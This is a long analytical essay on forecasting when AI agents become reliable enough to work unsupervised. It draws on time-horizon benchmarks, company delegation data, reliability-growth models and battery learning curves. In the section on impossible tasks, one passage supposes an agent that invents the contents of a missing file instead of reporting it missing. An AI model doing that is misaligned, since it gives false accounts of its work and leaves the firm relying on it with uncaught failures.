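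Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only a little across models released over 24 months, and more slowly than accuracy. This finding also bears on whether the trend holds at higher success rates. The researchers tested 15 models on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. They repeated tasks, reworded instructions and made tools fail on purpose to see whether the agents' behaviour changed.

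METR's expectation could still be right, because the two groups measure different things. Rabanser and colleagues try to separate reliability from accuracy, so an agent that always fails the same half of its tasks can score well on consistency. A 99% horizon combines the two, and it can rise just because the agent can do more tasks. But the result is a reason not to assume that an agent becomes predictable or robust as fast as its horizon grows. For example, a firm that plans to check only the low-confidence results needs progress in predictability, which the time horizon doesn't measure.

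### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which extended the work to much longer tasks and to more open-ended ones. By then the old suite had become too easy for the best agents, and METR had been warning since May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

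The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for this length at the end of the year had been 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

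If a working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and if the slope is still 0.57, the 99% horizon has risen to about 45 seconds. It would need to double about ten more times to reach 12 hours. However, part of the apparent rise since Opus 4.6 could come from the change in the task suite.

The results on judgment were much worse. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

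A likely reason for the split is how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, which is easiest when a program can check them, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The 3.6-month doubling time is therefore evidence about checkable tasks, and a forecaster needs a further argument to apply it to other tasks. For example, checking that an invoice adds up is much closer to METR's coding tasks than deciding whether an unusual charge is legitimate.

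METR's earlier work found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different time horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Agents also did worse on messier tasks. Their scores dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by an automatic test, since code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to a colleague.

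The research group Epoch AI ran a small test of this kind in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch sets for employees, not even the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities.

### Delegated work at OpenAI

Data from inside AI companies come closer to what a forecaster wants to know, since they cover tasks that somebody needed done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November post, covers tasks that the company's own researchers hand to agents. In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March.

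Success depended greatly on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model) but failed on 75% of those that involved complex code for inference (running a finished model). If the tasks were of similar length and the slope was 0.57, this gap is equivalent to a 70-fold difference in horizon, or about six doublings. An average of 46% would then be a poor guide to either kind of work. A forecast for "research agents" in general could be years too late for monitoring and years too early for inference code.

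These figures look modest beside OpenAI's announcement two months earlier, in September, that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), was a previous post under the same main title. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The figures and the announcement can both be true, because an agent that only sometimes completes a three-day task meets this definition, but the researcher still has to check whether it succeeded each time.

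Delegated tasks are not a random sample of research work. Researchers presumably hand over tasks they expect an agent to complete, which raises the success rate. They also hand over harder work as agents improve, as OpenAI reports happened during 2026. If tasks grew harder even within the two-to-four-hour range, the rise from 23% to 46% understates how much agents improved.

### The gap between benchmarks and real work

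In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) uses the company data to argue against any extrapolation from METR's chart. Naam compares horizons at 80% success from work inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons that METR's trend would imply for the same models. Naam infers the implied horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. They are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

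Naam also compares the internal figures with an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best AI on September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. These ratios are much bigger than 33 and 41 mainly because this comparison doesn't match the models, so the matched ratios are the fairer test of whether benchmarks exaggerate.

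A curve through OpenAI's 12-minute figure and its 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours has a slope of about 0.58, almost the same as Opus 4.6's on METR's tasks. On these rough numbers, moving from benchmarks to real work shortens the horizon by about the same factor at every success rate. If that holds, forecasters could keep METR's curve and start it lower.

Naam argues that the gap is also growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose far more slowly than the extrapolations implied. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's other data, in which success rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. With a slope of 0.57, that means the horizon grew about sixfold, doubling every 2.6 months, which is faster than METR's trend. The periods differ, and researchers may have changed what they delegated, which could explain the discrepancy. But agents may also have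 become much better at tasks they used to fail while remaining almost as likely to fail short ones. In that case the 80% horizon really would lag behind the 50% horizon, and METR's premise about higher reliability would be wrong for this kind of work.

Naam records three objections to the comparison. One is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure. Naam needs it because METR has not measured all the models involved, but converting the index to a time horizon adds error, especially for horizons longer than METR's older suite could measure well. Still, the error would have to be five doublings to remove a 33-fold gap, and the full confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is narrower than that.

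Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, so that data from those two companies understate what the best agents can do. This is difficult to test because Anthropic has not published comparable figures, for which Naam criticises the company. To close the gap, Anthropic's lead would have to equal about 18 months of progress at the recent pace. Its Claude Fable 5.2 fell short of Epoch's standard for employees, as did other models, which counts against a lead of that size, at least for the models Anthropic has released.

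The objection about impossible tasks seems the most serious. Some tasks that researchers delegate are impossible because the idea is wrong, the instructions are contradictory or the agent lacks access to a file. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite, but a company's records include them. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With a slope of 0.57, this makes the measured 80% horizon 11 times shorter. If 17% were impossible, that alone would account for the 33-fold gap. At 20% or more, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

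But a constant share of impossible tasks shortens the horizon by the same factor every year, so it can't explain a growing gap. How much these tasks matter to a firm also depends on what the agent does with them. The firm loses little if the agent reports that a file is missing, but if the agent invents the contents, the firm has an uncaught failure, and the low figure from real work is the right starting point.

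A forecaster who accepts the 33-fold gap and expects it to stay constant should add the time five doublings take to any date based on METR's chart. That is a year and a half if horizons double every 3.6 months and almost three years if they double every seven.

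## The rate of improvement: four models of how failures become rarer

To turn a gap in reliability into a date, a forecaster has to assume how fast failures become rarer. People often take this assumption from a past case, such as driverless cars or batteries, without noticing. Different assumptions can fit the same early data and still give dates many years apart.

### Equal effort per nine

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress there had been a "march of nines", in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". Karpathy thought Tesla had gone through two or three nines in his five years and had more to go.

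If a nine takes *k* units of effort and the failure rate starts at *f*₀, then after *E* units it is

*f* = *f*₀ × 10^(−*E*/*k*).

Equal effort per nine means equal time per nine only if effort per year stays constant. Suppose a team of fixed size needs two years per nine, which is about the pace Karpathy described. Two nines then take four years. If the team's yearly effort instead doubles every year, the same two nines take two years and three months.

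Karpathy was estimating from memory and didn't say whether he was counting failures per mile, per trip or per decision. The Technium blog post *The March of Nines* describes the idea that each nine takes equal effort as workplace folklore, and adds that some technologists think each nine takes ten times as much effort as the last. In that case, a team that spent two years on one nine would need 20 years for the next.

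### The experience curve

An experience curve relates failures to accumulated experience instead of effort:

*y* = *a* × *x*^(−*b*).

Here *y* is the failure rate (or the cost), *x* is cumulative experience, such as units built or tasks attempted, and *b* sets how quickly *y* falls as *x* grows. With *b* = 0.5, each doubling of experience cuts failures by 29%. Each additional nine of reliability takes 10^(1/*b*) times as much experience, which is 100 times when *b* is 0.5 and ten times when *b* is 1. The technologists' tenfold rule is therefore an experience curve with *b* = 1, if effort means experience.

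The cost version is called Wright's law. Theodore Wright found in 1936 that the cost of building an aircraft design fell along such a curve as more were built. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright credited workers' growing experience, their use of materials and better tools. In 1964 an engineer named Duane found a similar pattern in failures during testing. His data came from five types of system, which, according to the reliability engineers' society SaRS, included aircraft generators and a jet engine. Larry Crow later gave the pattern a statistical basis for the US Army's AMSAA, so engineers call it the Duane or Crow-AMSAA model.

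The page *Power law (Duane) model* in the handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, gives typical values of *b* between 0.3 and 0.6 for industrial testing. Adding a nine of reliability takes 46 times as much experience at 0.6 and about 2,200 times as much at 0.3.

Duane plotted the average failure rate since testing began, so it is easy to start a forecast from that average instead of the current rate. In NIST's worked example, a system fails ten times in 1,500 hours, an average of one failure every 150 hours. Most of the failures came early, so the current rate on the fitted curve is lower, at one every 310 hours. A forecaster who started from the average would use a failure rate about twice the current one and, with *b* at 0.5, would overestimate the experience needed by a factor of four.

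The calendar date depends on how fast experience grows. With *b* = 0.5, a nine takes 6.6 years if total experience doubles every year, but only two years if it grows tenfold every year. In both cases failures fall by a constant percentage per year. If experience grows exponentially, so that *x* = *x*₀*e*^(*rt*), the curve becomes

*y* = *a* × *x*₀^(−*b*) × *e*^(−*brt*),

which is a steady exponential decline with time. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, studied 51 products and technologies and found that cumulative production mostly did grow this smoothly. Forecasts from experience were therefore about as accurate as forecasts from time alone.

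Karpathy's recollection fits an experience curve too. If Tesla's useful experience had grown tenfold a year and *b* had been 0.5, the team would have gained two and a half nines in five years.

The steady decline lasts only as long as experience keeps growing exponentially. Suppose total experience has doubled every year, but each new year now adds only as much as the final year of doubling did. The next nine then takes 198 years instead of 6.6.

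The US National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) questions long extrapolations even in the field where these curves are standard. Its panel accepted the curves for planning tests and tracking progress, but not for predicting when a system will reach a required reliability, unless the models have been thoroughly validated. The panel expected that validation would usually show the models failing beyond the very near future. One reason is that improvement is specific to the conditions of use. For example, engineers who fix every fault that appears in cold weather may see reliability drop when they test the system in hot weather.

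### A long tail of rare situations

An experience curve describes a pattern without explaining it. One possible explanation is that common problems turn up early and developers fix them, leaving a long list of rarer ones. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) works this out for a very simple learner that correctly handles every situation it has already met and fails on all others.

Suppose an agent that processes invoices learns this way, and number the kinds of invoice from most to least common. If kind *i* has frequency *θᵢ*, the chance that the next invoice is of a kind the agent hasn't met after *n* invoices is

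Σ *θᵢ*(1 − *θᵢ*)^*n*.

If the frequencies fall as *i*^(−2), the tenth kind is about a hundred times rarer than the first. Kind *i* appears roughly once in *i*² invoices, so after *n* invoices the agent has seen most kinds up to number √*n* and few beyond it. The frequencies of the kinds it has not seen add up to about 1/√*n*. Hutter's more exact figure is 0.886/√*n*, or about 9% after 100 invoices and 0.9% after 10,000. This total follows an experience curve with *b* = 0.5.

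More generally, frequencies that fall as *i*^(−(*α*+1)) give *b* = *α*/(1 + *α*). Each additional nine takes 32 times as much experience if frequencies fall as *i*^(−3), and 1,000 times as much if they fall only as *i*^(−1.5).

The same model can produce equal effort per nine. If there are only *m* kinds of invoice, all equally common, the share not yet seen after *n* invoices is about *e*^(−*n*/*m*), and each extra nine takes another 2.3*m* invoices. So Karpathy's rule would hold literally for a system with a limited number of similarly common faults. With an endless supply of ever rarer faults, it would hold only if experience grew exponentially.

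Hutter's learner only memorises, and Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) derives the same exponent for deep networks that classify artificial data. But the result doesn't apply to predicting the next word or symbol, which is how language models do most of their early learning. In that task, the slow improvement comes from networks gradually picking up relations between more distant parts of the text. The long tail is therefore a plausible mechanism for agents, but the exponent of 0.5 is only an illustration.

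### A floor that experience does not lower

Some failures don't depend on experience. If an invoice doesn't show which department ordered the goods, an agent can't work it out by processing a million other invoices. Ambiguous requests and faulty specifications have the same effect. Adding a constant *c* for such failures gives

*y* = *c* + *a* × *x*^(−*b*),

and the failure rate levels off at *c*.

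Flaws in the test can also put a floor under the measured failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, because other researchers had found wrong answers or ambiguous instructions in the remaining 24.

Military engineers estimate the floor from how many failures they intend to fix and how well the fixes work. The US Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) calls the best reachable reliability the "growth potential". If developers address a share *m* of the initial failures, and each fix removes a share *d* of the failures it targets, the failure rate can't fall below *f*₀(1 − *md*), where *f*₀ is the initial failure rate. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of tasks. If its developers address 95% of those failures with fixes that are 80% effective, it will still fail on 2.4% of tasks. Getting from 10% to 0.1% requires *md* to be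 at least 99%, so both shares must be at least 99%. In practice this means returning to the same faults several times.

In *The abcd Reliability Growth Model*, NASA engineer Harry Jones looked for floors in 14 sets of military test data. The final failure rate averaged 14.4% of the initial one, an improvement of less than one nine. That figure overstates the floor, because Jones calculated the final rate from all the failures in a test, including early ones that engineers had since fixed. Ten of the tests had fewer than 20 failures, and some systems might have kept improving if testing had continued.

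Lowering a floor requires changing the design. An invoice agent, for instance, might need permission to email the supplier with questions. Jones notes that a major redesign can raise the reliability a system eventually reaches but also adds new faults that require another round of testing to remove. The Technium goes further and argues that each additional nine of reliability requires a new way of working. For example, a web service that is available 99.9% of the time needs new backup systems and monitoring to reach 99.99%.

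### From 10% to 0.1% under each model

Suppose an invoice agent has handled 10,000 invoices and now fails on 10% of them. The firm wants a failure rate of 0.1%, two nines better. Over the next year the agent handles another 30,000 invoices, developers correct the faults that the clerk finds, and the failure rate falls to 5%. The table shows what each model implies for that first year, and how long the agent would take to get from 10% to 0.1% for different rates of growth in experience after that year.

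| Model | Failure rate after 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 invoices | 30,000 more invoices each year | Total doubles each year | Total grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effort per nine, constant yearly effort | 7.9%, 6.3%, 5% | 6.6 years | 6.6 years | 6.6 years |
| Experience curve, *b* = 0.5 | 7.1%, 5.8%, 5% | 3,333 years | 12.3 years | 4.4 years |
| Long tail, with targeted tests after the first year | 7.1%, 5.8%, 5% | 334 years | 9 years | 3.4 years |
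| Floor of 3.3%, with *b* = 1 above it | 6.7%, 5.6%, 5% | Never | Never | Never |

If the clerk checks a sample of 1,000 invoices at each point, the measured failure rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. All four models fit within that margin. Checking every invoice would start to distinguish the equal-effort model from the other three, but the experience-curve and floor models would still be hard to tell apart.

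With ordinary invoices, a long tail whose frequencies fall as *i*^(−2) gives the same dates as the experience curve. The table assumes that developers use the long-tail explanation to speed up improvement, by testing the agent on sets of invoices in which unfamiliar kinds are ten times as common as in real work, so that each test invoice is worth about ten ordinary ones. This saves more than three years if experience doubles annually, but it works only for rare cases that developers can find or imagine in advance.

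A floor below the target can still delay reaching it. If 0.05% of invoices were impossible to process correctly, the first year's results would look almost the same. But with *b* at 0.5, the agent would need four times as much experience to reach the 0.1% target, which would take two more years if experience doubled annually.

Real test data can be just as ambiguous. Jones reanalysed a set of 56 failures that Crow had used as an example. A line through Duane's plot gives a *b* of 0.283, so the next nine of reliability would take about 3,400 times as much testing. Crow's statistical method gives 0.073, so it would take 50 trillion times as much. Jones argues that both estimates are wrong, because the failure rate dropped quickly in the first 100 hours and then stopped falling.

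### Telling the models apart

More data from the same agent would help distinguish the models, provided the tasks stay comparable. If the firm keeps adding 30,000 invoices a year, the failure rate in year five would be 0.3% under equal effort, 2.5% under the experience curve and 3.8% with the floor. On a graph with a logarithmic scale for failures, equal effort gives a straight line against effort. An experience curve gives a straight line only if experience is also on a logarithmic scale, and a floor makes either line flatten.

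Time and experience are hard to separate when both grow smoothly. Lafond and colleagues show that irregular growth in experience makes its effect easier to estimate. If the firm took over a competitor and its invoice volume suddenly tripled, the experience curve would predict that failures fall faster. The equal-effort model would predict no change in the pace unless the firm also hired more developers.

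The kinds of failure may be more informative than the failure rate. With a long tail, most remaining failures should be of kinds nobody has seen before. If frequencies fall as *i*^(−2), the number of different kinds seen should roughly double each time the number of invoices quadruples. With a limited set of faults, new kinds should stop appearing. With a floor, the same kinds keep coming back after developers have tried to fix them. A firm can test for missing information by giving the failed invoices to an experienced clerk who can see only what the agent saw. If the clerk can't process them either, more training is unlikely to help.

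### Whether general models break the pattern

All of these models treat improvement as gradual, but one training run can change how a general AI system handles thousands of situations at once. Patel put a version of this objection to Karpathy, arguing that much of the work on driverless cars went into basic perception and the common sense to handle unfamiliar events, such as a person waving traffic down the road. Today's AI systems already have much of this, so deploying them in a new field might be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. In Hutter's terms, a general system can handle many situations that are new to it, so the long tail matters less.

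Karpathy replied that he didn't know how much came without extra work, since language models still had many gaps, and that software engineering covers far more than driving, which is a single task. But within months he had partly changed his mind. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, he concluded that coding agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025. This is what a sudden, broad gain would look like to someone using the agents. But according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is unrecognizable now that AI agents actually work*, he still thought they needed human direction and oversight, so this wasn't a gain in unsupervised reliability.

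Reliability measurements give the objection less support. The slight improvement that Rabanser and colleagues found was mainly on structured customer-service tasks, and there was barely any on GAIA's more open-ended tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of attempting a task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) finds that larger open models make fewer errors per step, but the correlation with size is only 0.36, so size accounts for about 13% of the variation.

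Sudden gains can also fit a steady trend. If each year's new model removes half of the remaining failures, adding a nine of reliability takes 3.3 years, as in the equal-effort row of the table. General models would bring the date forward if each release removed a larger share of failures than past technologies did, and kept doing so as the remaining failures became rarer. A release that removes 90% of failures adds a nine at once. But if those were mostly the common failures, the next release might remove far fewer, and neither release would supply a department name that is missing from the invoice.

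## Battery costs: what a smooth learning curve does and does not show

Among the past cases that people cite for AI agents, lithium-ion batteries come closest to a textbook experience curve. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production. Forecasters who apply the battery record to AI usually want its smooth curve, but using the record also means adopting its pace, which is slower than people tend to assume.

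### Prices since 1991

The first lithium-ion cells went on sale in 1991. Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, gathered 25 series of cell prices and combined the most reliable. They found that the inflation-adjusted price of a kilowatt-hour of storage had fallen by about 97%. Between 1992 and 2016 it fell by an average of 13% a year, and by 20% with each doubling of the number of cells made. Measured in energy, the yearly market had grown about 50,000-fold since 1992, or nearly 16 doublings.

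At a decline of 13% a year, battery prices take about 16.5 years to fall tenfold. If an AI agent's failure rate fell at that pace, each additional nine of reliability, meaning a tenfold cut in failures, would take just as long, and going from 10% failures to 0.1% would take about 33 years. People who cite batteries as grounds for optimism must therefore expect AI systems to gain experience much faster than battery makers did.

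The research firm BloombergNEF tracks the price of complete battery packs, which contain many cells plus their housing and electronics. The price fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, an average of about 16% a year, and the only yearly rise came in 2022. In *New Record Lows for Battery Prices*, McKerracher, BloombergNEF's head of transport research, listed falling battery prices among the trends the car industry can count on every year.

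The next survey, published on December 1, 2026, showed that prices had risen 5%, to $117. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) gives the 2025 price as $111, which is the earlier $108 adjusted for inflation. BloombergNEF had expected a 3% fall, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025). Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* attributes the rise to American tariffs, new Chinese taxes and strong demand for grid-storage batteries. Prices rose 23% for grid-storage packs but only 2% for electric-car packs.

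If the price had kept falling by 16% a year, it would have been about $93 in 2026, so the actual price is about 16 months behind the trend. That delay matters a lot to someone who has promised a particular price in a particular year, but little to someone forecasting a decade ahead, especially if BloombergNEF is right that prices will start falling again, though more slowly.

### One technology, several learning rates

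Choosing batteries as the reference class doesn't settle which learning rate to use. Earlier studies estimated rates from 14% to 30%, partly because they used different price data. When Ziegler and Trancik extended the trends in those data, the projected year in which cells would reach $75 per kilowatt-hour ranged from 2009 to 2027. They also got a wide range of learning rates from a single price series by changing the start and end years.

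Applied to AI, these differences become very large. The table assumes that an agent's failure rate falls from 10% to 0.1% along a battery-like curve:

| Learning rate | Extra experience per nine | Years if total experience doubles annually | Years if it grows tenfold annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% (lowest earlier estimate) | 39,000 times | 31 | 9 |
| 20% (Ziegler and Trancik) | 1,300 times | 21 | 6 |
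| 30% (highest earlier estimate) | 88 times | 13 | 4 |

Two forecasters could agree that AI will improve "like batteries" and still disagree by 18 years.

They would also have to agree on whose experience counts. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that split water to make hydrogen, finds that projections using the same learning rate differ materially depending on how far experience in one region or with one variant lowers costs in others. For an invoice agent, experience could be counted as one firm's invoices, all invoices that agents have processed, or all the work that agents have done. These totals may grow at very different speeds.

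### How well past trends predicted costs

Battery prices are only one series, so their smoothness could be luck. A broader test is hindcasting, which means giving a method only the data available at some past date and scoring its forecasts against what followed. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas this way on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. The experience curve forecast best, but a simple exponential trend over time was close behind.

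One formula, which combined time and cumulative production, matched past data well but forecast so badly that it was dropped from the comparison. A close fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that a model will forecast well. The test also used actual production figures for the later years in the experience curve's forecasts, an advantage real forecasters lack.

Errors were larger for forecasts further into the future. Using data through 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they predicted 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

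Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast such errors should grow. Their method starts from the latest cost and extends the average of the last *m* yearly changes. In its simplest version, the squared error of a forecast *τ* years ahead, measured in logarithms, is proportional to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*.

The first term comes from random shocks, such as a tariff, which accumulate over time. The second comes from misjudging the trend, and it dominates when the record is short and the forecast is long. To match the data, Farmer and Lafond also had to let one year's shock carry over into the next, which made the errors larger.

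They tested the result on 53 technologies with *m* set to five, making 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew much as predicted. The forecasts had no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

The full formula, with the values they estimated for solar panels, gives these typical errors (one standard deviation), assuming the yearly noise is known:

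| Years ahead | Forecast from 33 yearly changes | Forecast from 5 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Factor of 1.6 | Factor of 1.8 |
| 10 | Factor of 2.1 | Factor of 2.9 |
| 20 | Factor of 3.2 | Factor of 7.1 |

AI agents belong nearer the right-hand column, since METR's record of time horizons begins in 2019. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also had noisier trends, so rapid progress doesn't remove the problem. The noise in a typical year was about three-quarters as large as the year's improvement. If agents are similar, and we use five yearly changes to predict that they will reach some level in five years, the prediction will typically be off by about three years of progress.

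These tests are still the best argument for using a trend at all. They covered many technologies, included forecasts that could have turned out wrong, and gave a measure of how wrong the next forecast is likely to be, whereas a forecast based on a single analogy has none of these features.

### Experts who expected too little

Experts often underestimated how quickly clean energy would get cheaper. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared expert surveys with trend models by scoring their forecasts of 2019 costs. The trend models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often, partly because the experts gave narrower ranges. Both methods erred in the same direction, with central forecasts that were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think government policies and market forces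 had changed the whole energy sector in ways that neither past data nor expert opinion had captured.

The forecasts extended at most ten years ahead. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists six technologies: nuclear power, solar panels, two kinds of wind power and two kinds of equipment for making hydrogen. Batteries were not included. Because the six technologies were related, they count as fewer than six independent tests.

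*Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (Hoekstra and Alkemade, 2025) reanalysed 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks. A line through the forecasts put battery packs at $170 per kilowatt-hour in 2030 and $100 in 2050. By 2024, average pack prices had already fallen to about the level forecast for 2050. The experts had also kept lowering their forecasts as prices fell, so they seemed to be following the trend rather than adding information to it.

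This comparison overstates the experts' error, because trucks use more expensive packs than cars do. According to Kothari, packs for buses and commercial vehicles cost $107 in China in 2026, close to the experts' figure for 2050, but $207 elsewhere. Outside China, the price would have to fall by almost 5% a year to reach the $170 they forecast for 2030. The experts were far too pessimistic about the average pack and about Chinese trucks, but perhaps not about trucks elsewhere.

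A forecaster might reasonably infer that people who doubt rapid AI progress will be wrong in the same way. Cotra's January forecast of agents' time horizons was also too low, which gives this some support. But that forecast concerned 50% success on checkable tasks, so it is weak evidence about whether people also underestimate progress at 99.9% success.

Experts have also been too optimistic about costs. Farmer and Lafond cite a finding that, for several decades, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three. It is fair to say that experts have been too pessimistic about technologies that became cheap, but nobody knows in advance which ones will.

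### The technologies that drop out

Batteries are a famous example because they succeeded. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies but removed 13 whose costs had shown no statistically significant improvement. This suited their aim of testing forecasts for improving technologies, but it means their results describe how predictable progress is once it has been going on for some time, and can't be used to estimate how often technologies improve.

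The 13 include Brazilian ethanol, whose cost fell by about 5% a year but too irregularly to pass the test, and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive.

Among the 53 remaining technologies, the median cost decline was about 7% a year. Lithium-ion cells were not in the set, but their 13% annual decline would have ranked sixth, behind transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. A tenfold cost cut takes about 33 years at the median rate, compared with 16 at the lithium-ion rate. A forecaster who picks batteries has therefore chosen one of the fastest decliners, even among technologies with clear progress.

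An assumed learning rate can be badly wrong, as it was in nuclear construction. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined 107 American plants and estimated a learning rate of −115%, meaning that costs more than doubled with each doubling of capacity. Because mixing designs might have hidden some learning, they also examined the four most-used standard designs separately. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Even so, official guidelines and industry forecasts continued to use an assumed cost reduction of 1% to 10% per doubling.

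Nuclear plant costs rose largely for reasons outside the reactor. For one common design, indirect expenses such as engineering services, supervision and temporary site buildings accounted for 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. Factories make millions of battery cells under controlled conditions, whereas each nuclear plant is a separate construction project.

AI agents are partly like battery cells, because a company can copy a model exactly. But each firm that uses the model has its own records, permissions and approval rules, and these will cause some of the failures. The more an agent depends on such local arrangements, the less weight the battery curve should get in a forecast.

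*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a way for engineers to make this judgment before they know how a technology's costs will turn out. Experts rate how complex the technology is and how much customisation it needs, and researchers then assign it the range of learning rates seen in technologies with similar ratings. In a test on three kinds of solar and wind power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. Three successful technologies are a small and favourable sample, but a forecaster could rate an AI agent in the same way before deciding whether it resembles a battery or a power plant.

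Some technologies are missing from the cost databases. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of price and production data, which excluded any technology that never reached the market. Solid-state batteries, which replace the liquid between a cell's electrodes with a solid, would not have qualified. In December 2025, EVXL still described them as years away from mass production, although they come from the same industry as lithium-ion cells and draw on much of the same expertise. An experience curve can't be used to predict when they will arrive, because it requires data from existing production.

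*A non-academic perspective on the future of lithium-based batteries*, which gives an industry view, warns that overly aggressive timelines can attract naive investors to a new battery technology that ends up costing more than the one it was meant to replace.

Battery prices have followed a smooth curve partly because one improvement after another arrived in time. Hoekstra and Alkemade extend a learning rate of 28% to forecast a pack price of $27 in 2050, and say that reaching it will require new chemistries, preferably with solid electrolytes. Their forecast therefore assumes that improvements will keep arriving in time, and extending an AI agent's curve requires a similar assumption.

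### From prices to failure rates

Even a perfect forecast of average battery prices would not show how often batteries fail. Ziegler and Trancik list safety and the number of charging cycles among the qualities that price per kilowatt-hour doesn't capture. A maker can cut the price of a cell without making it less likely to catch fire. The closest battery equivalent to an AI agent's reliability would be the rate of dangerous cell failures, and people who cite the battery curve rarely mention that rate.

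Including other qualities can also change the measured rate of progress. When Ziegler and Trancik counted the energy stored per unit of volume as part of what buyers get, the learning rate rose from 20% to 27%. Progress in AI could similarly look faster or slower depending on whether a forecaster counts tasks completed, failures, or the harm those failures do.

Batteries also differ from unsupervised agents in how they reward partial progress. A pack that costs 10% less saves its buyer 10%. Now take the firm from the earlier example, which pays $5 to check an invoice and loses $5,000 on an uncaught failure. If it always chooses the cheaper of checking everything and checking nothing, its cost per invoice changes as follows:

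| Failure rate | Cheaper choice | Cost of checks or uncaught failures per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Check everything | $5 |
| 1% | Check everything | $5 |
| 0.1% | Either | $5 |
| 0.01% | Check nothing | $0.50 |

The first two nines of reliability only leave the firm with fewer mistakes to correct, while the third cuts the cost of review by 90%. This could slow improvement in reliability. Battery makers could gain experience by selling expensive early cells for portable electronics long before cars could use them. But if an agent isn't worth using while a clerk reads everything it does, it won't accumulate the experience that would make it reliable.

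The contrast is weaker for the economy as a whole. Batteries had thresholds too, since a price that suits a phone may be far too high for a truck. The market grew steadily because different uses became affordable at different prices. Office tasks also differ in how serious a failure would be, so agents might take them over one after another, and total unsupervised use could rise as smoothly as battery sales did. That would be a reason to forecast total use from the battery record, but not to predict from it when agents will take over any particular task.

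Computing cost per task is the part of an AI forecast that best fits the battery record. It is a measurable average, every reduction is useful, and it depends on an industry that mass-produces standard products. The hindcasts give some idea of how far to trust its trend.

Cheaper computing also makes it affordable to run an agent several times and take its most common answer, although this improves reliability less when the runs share errors. But the firm still has to pay for checking. If it spends $2 on computing and $5 on a clerk's check for each invoice, a tenfold fall in computing costs reduces the total from $7 to $5.20. The firm can save the other $5 only once the agent's failure rate falls below 0.1%, and battery prices can't be used to forecast when that will happen.

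## Driverless cars: how one history supports several different forecasts

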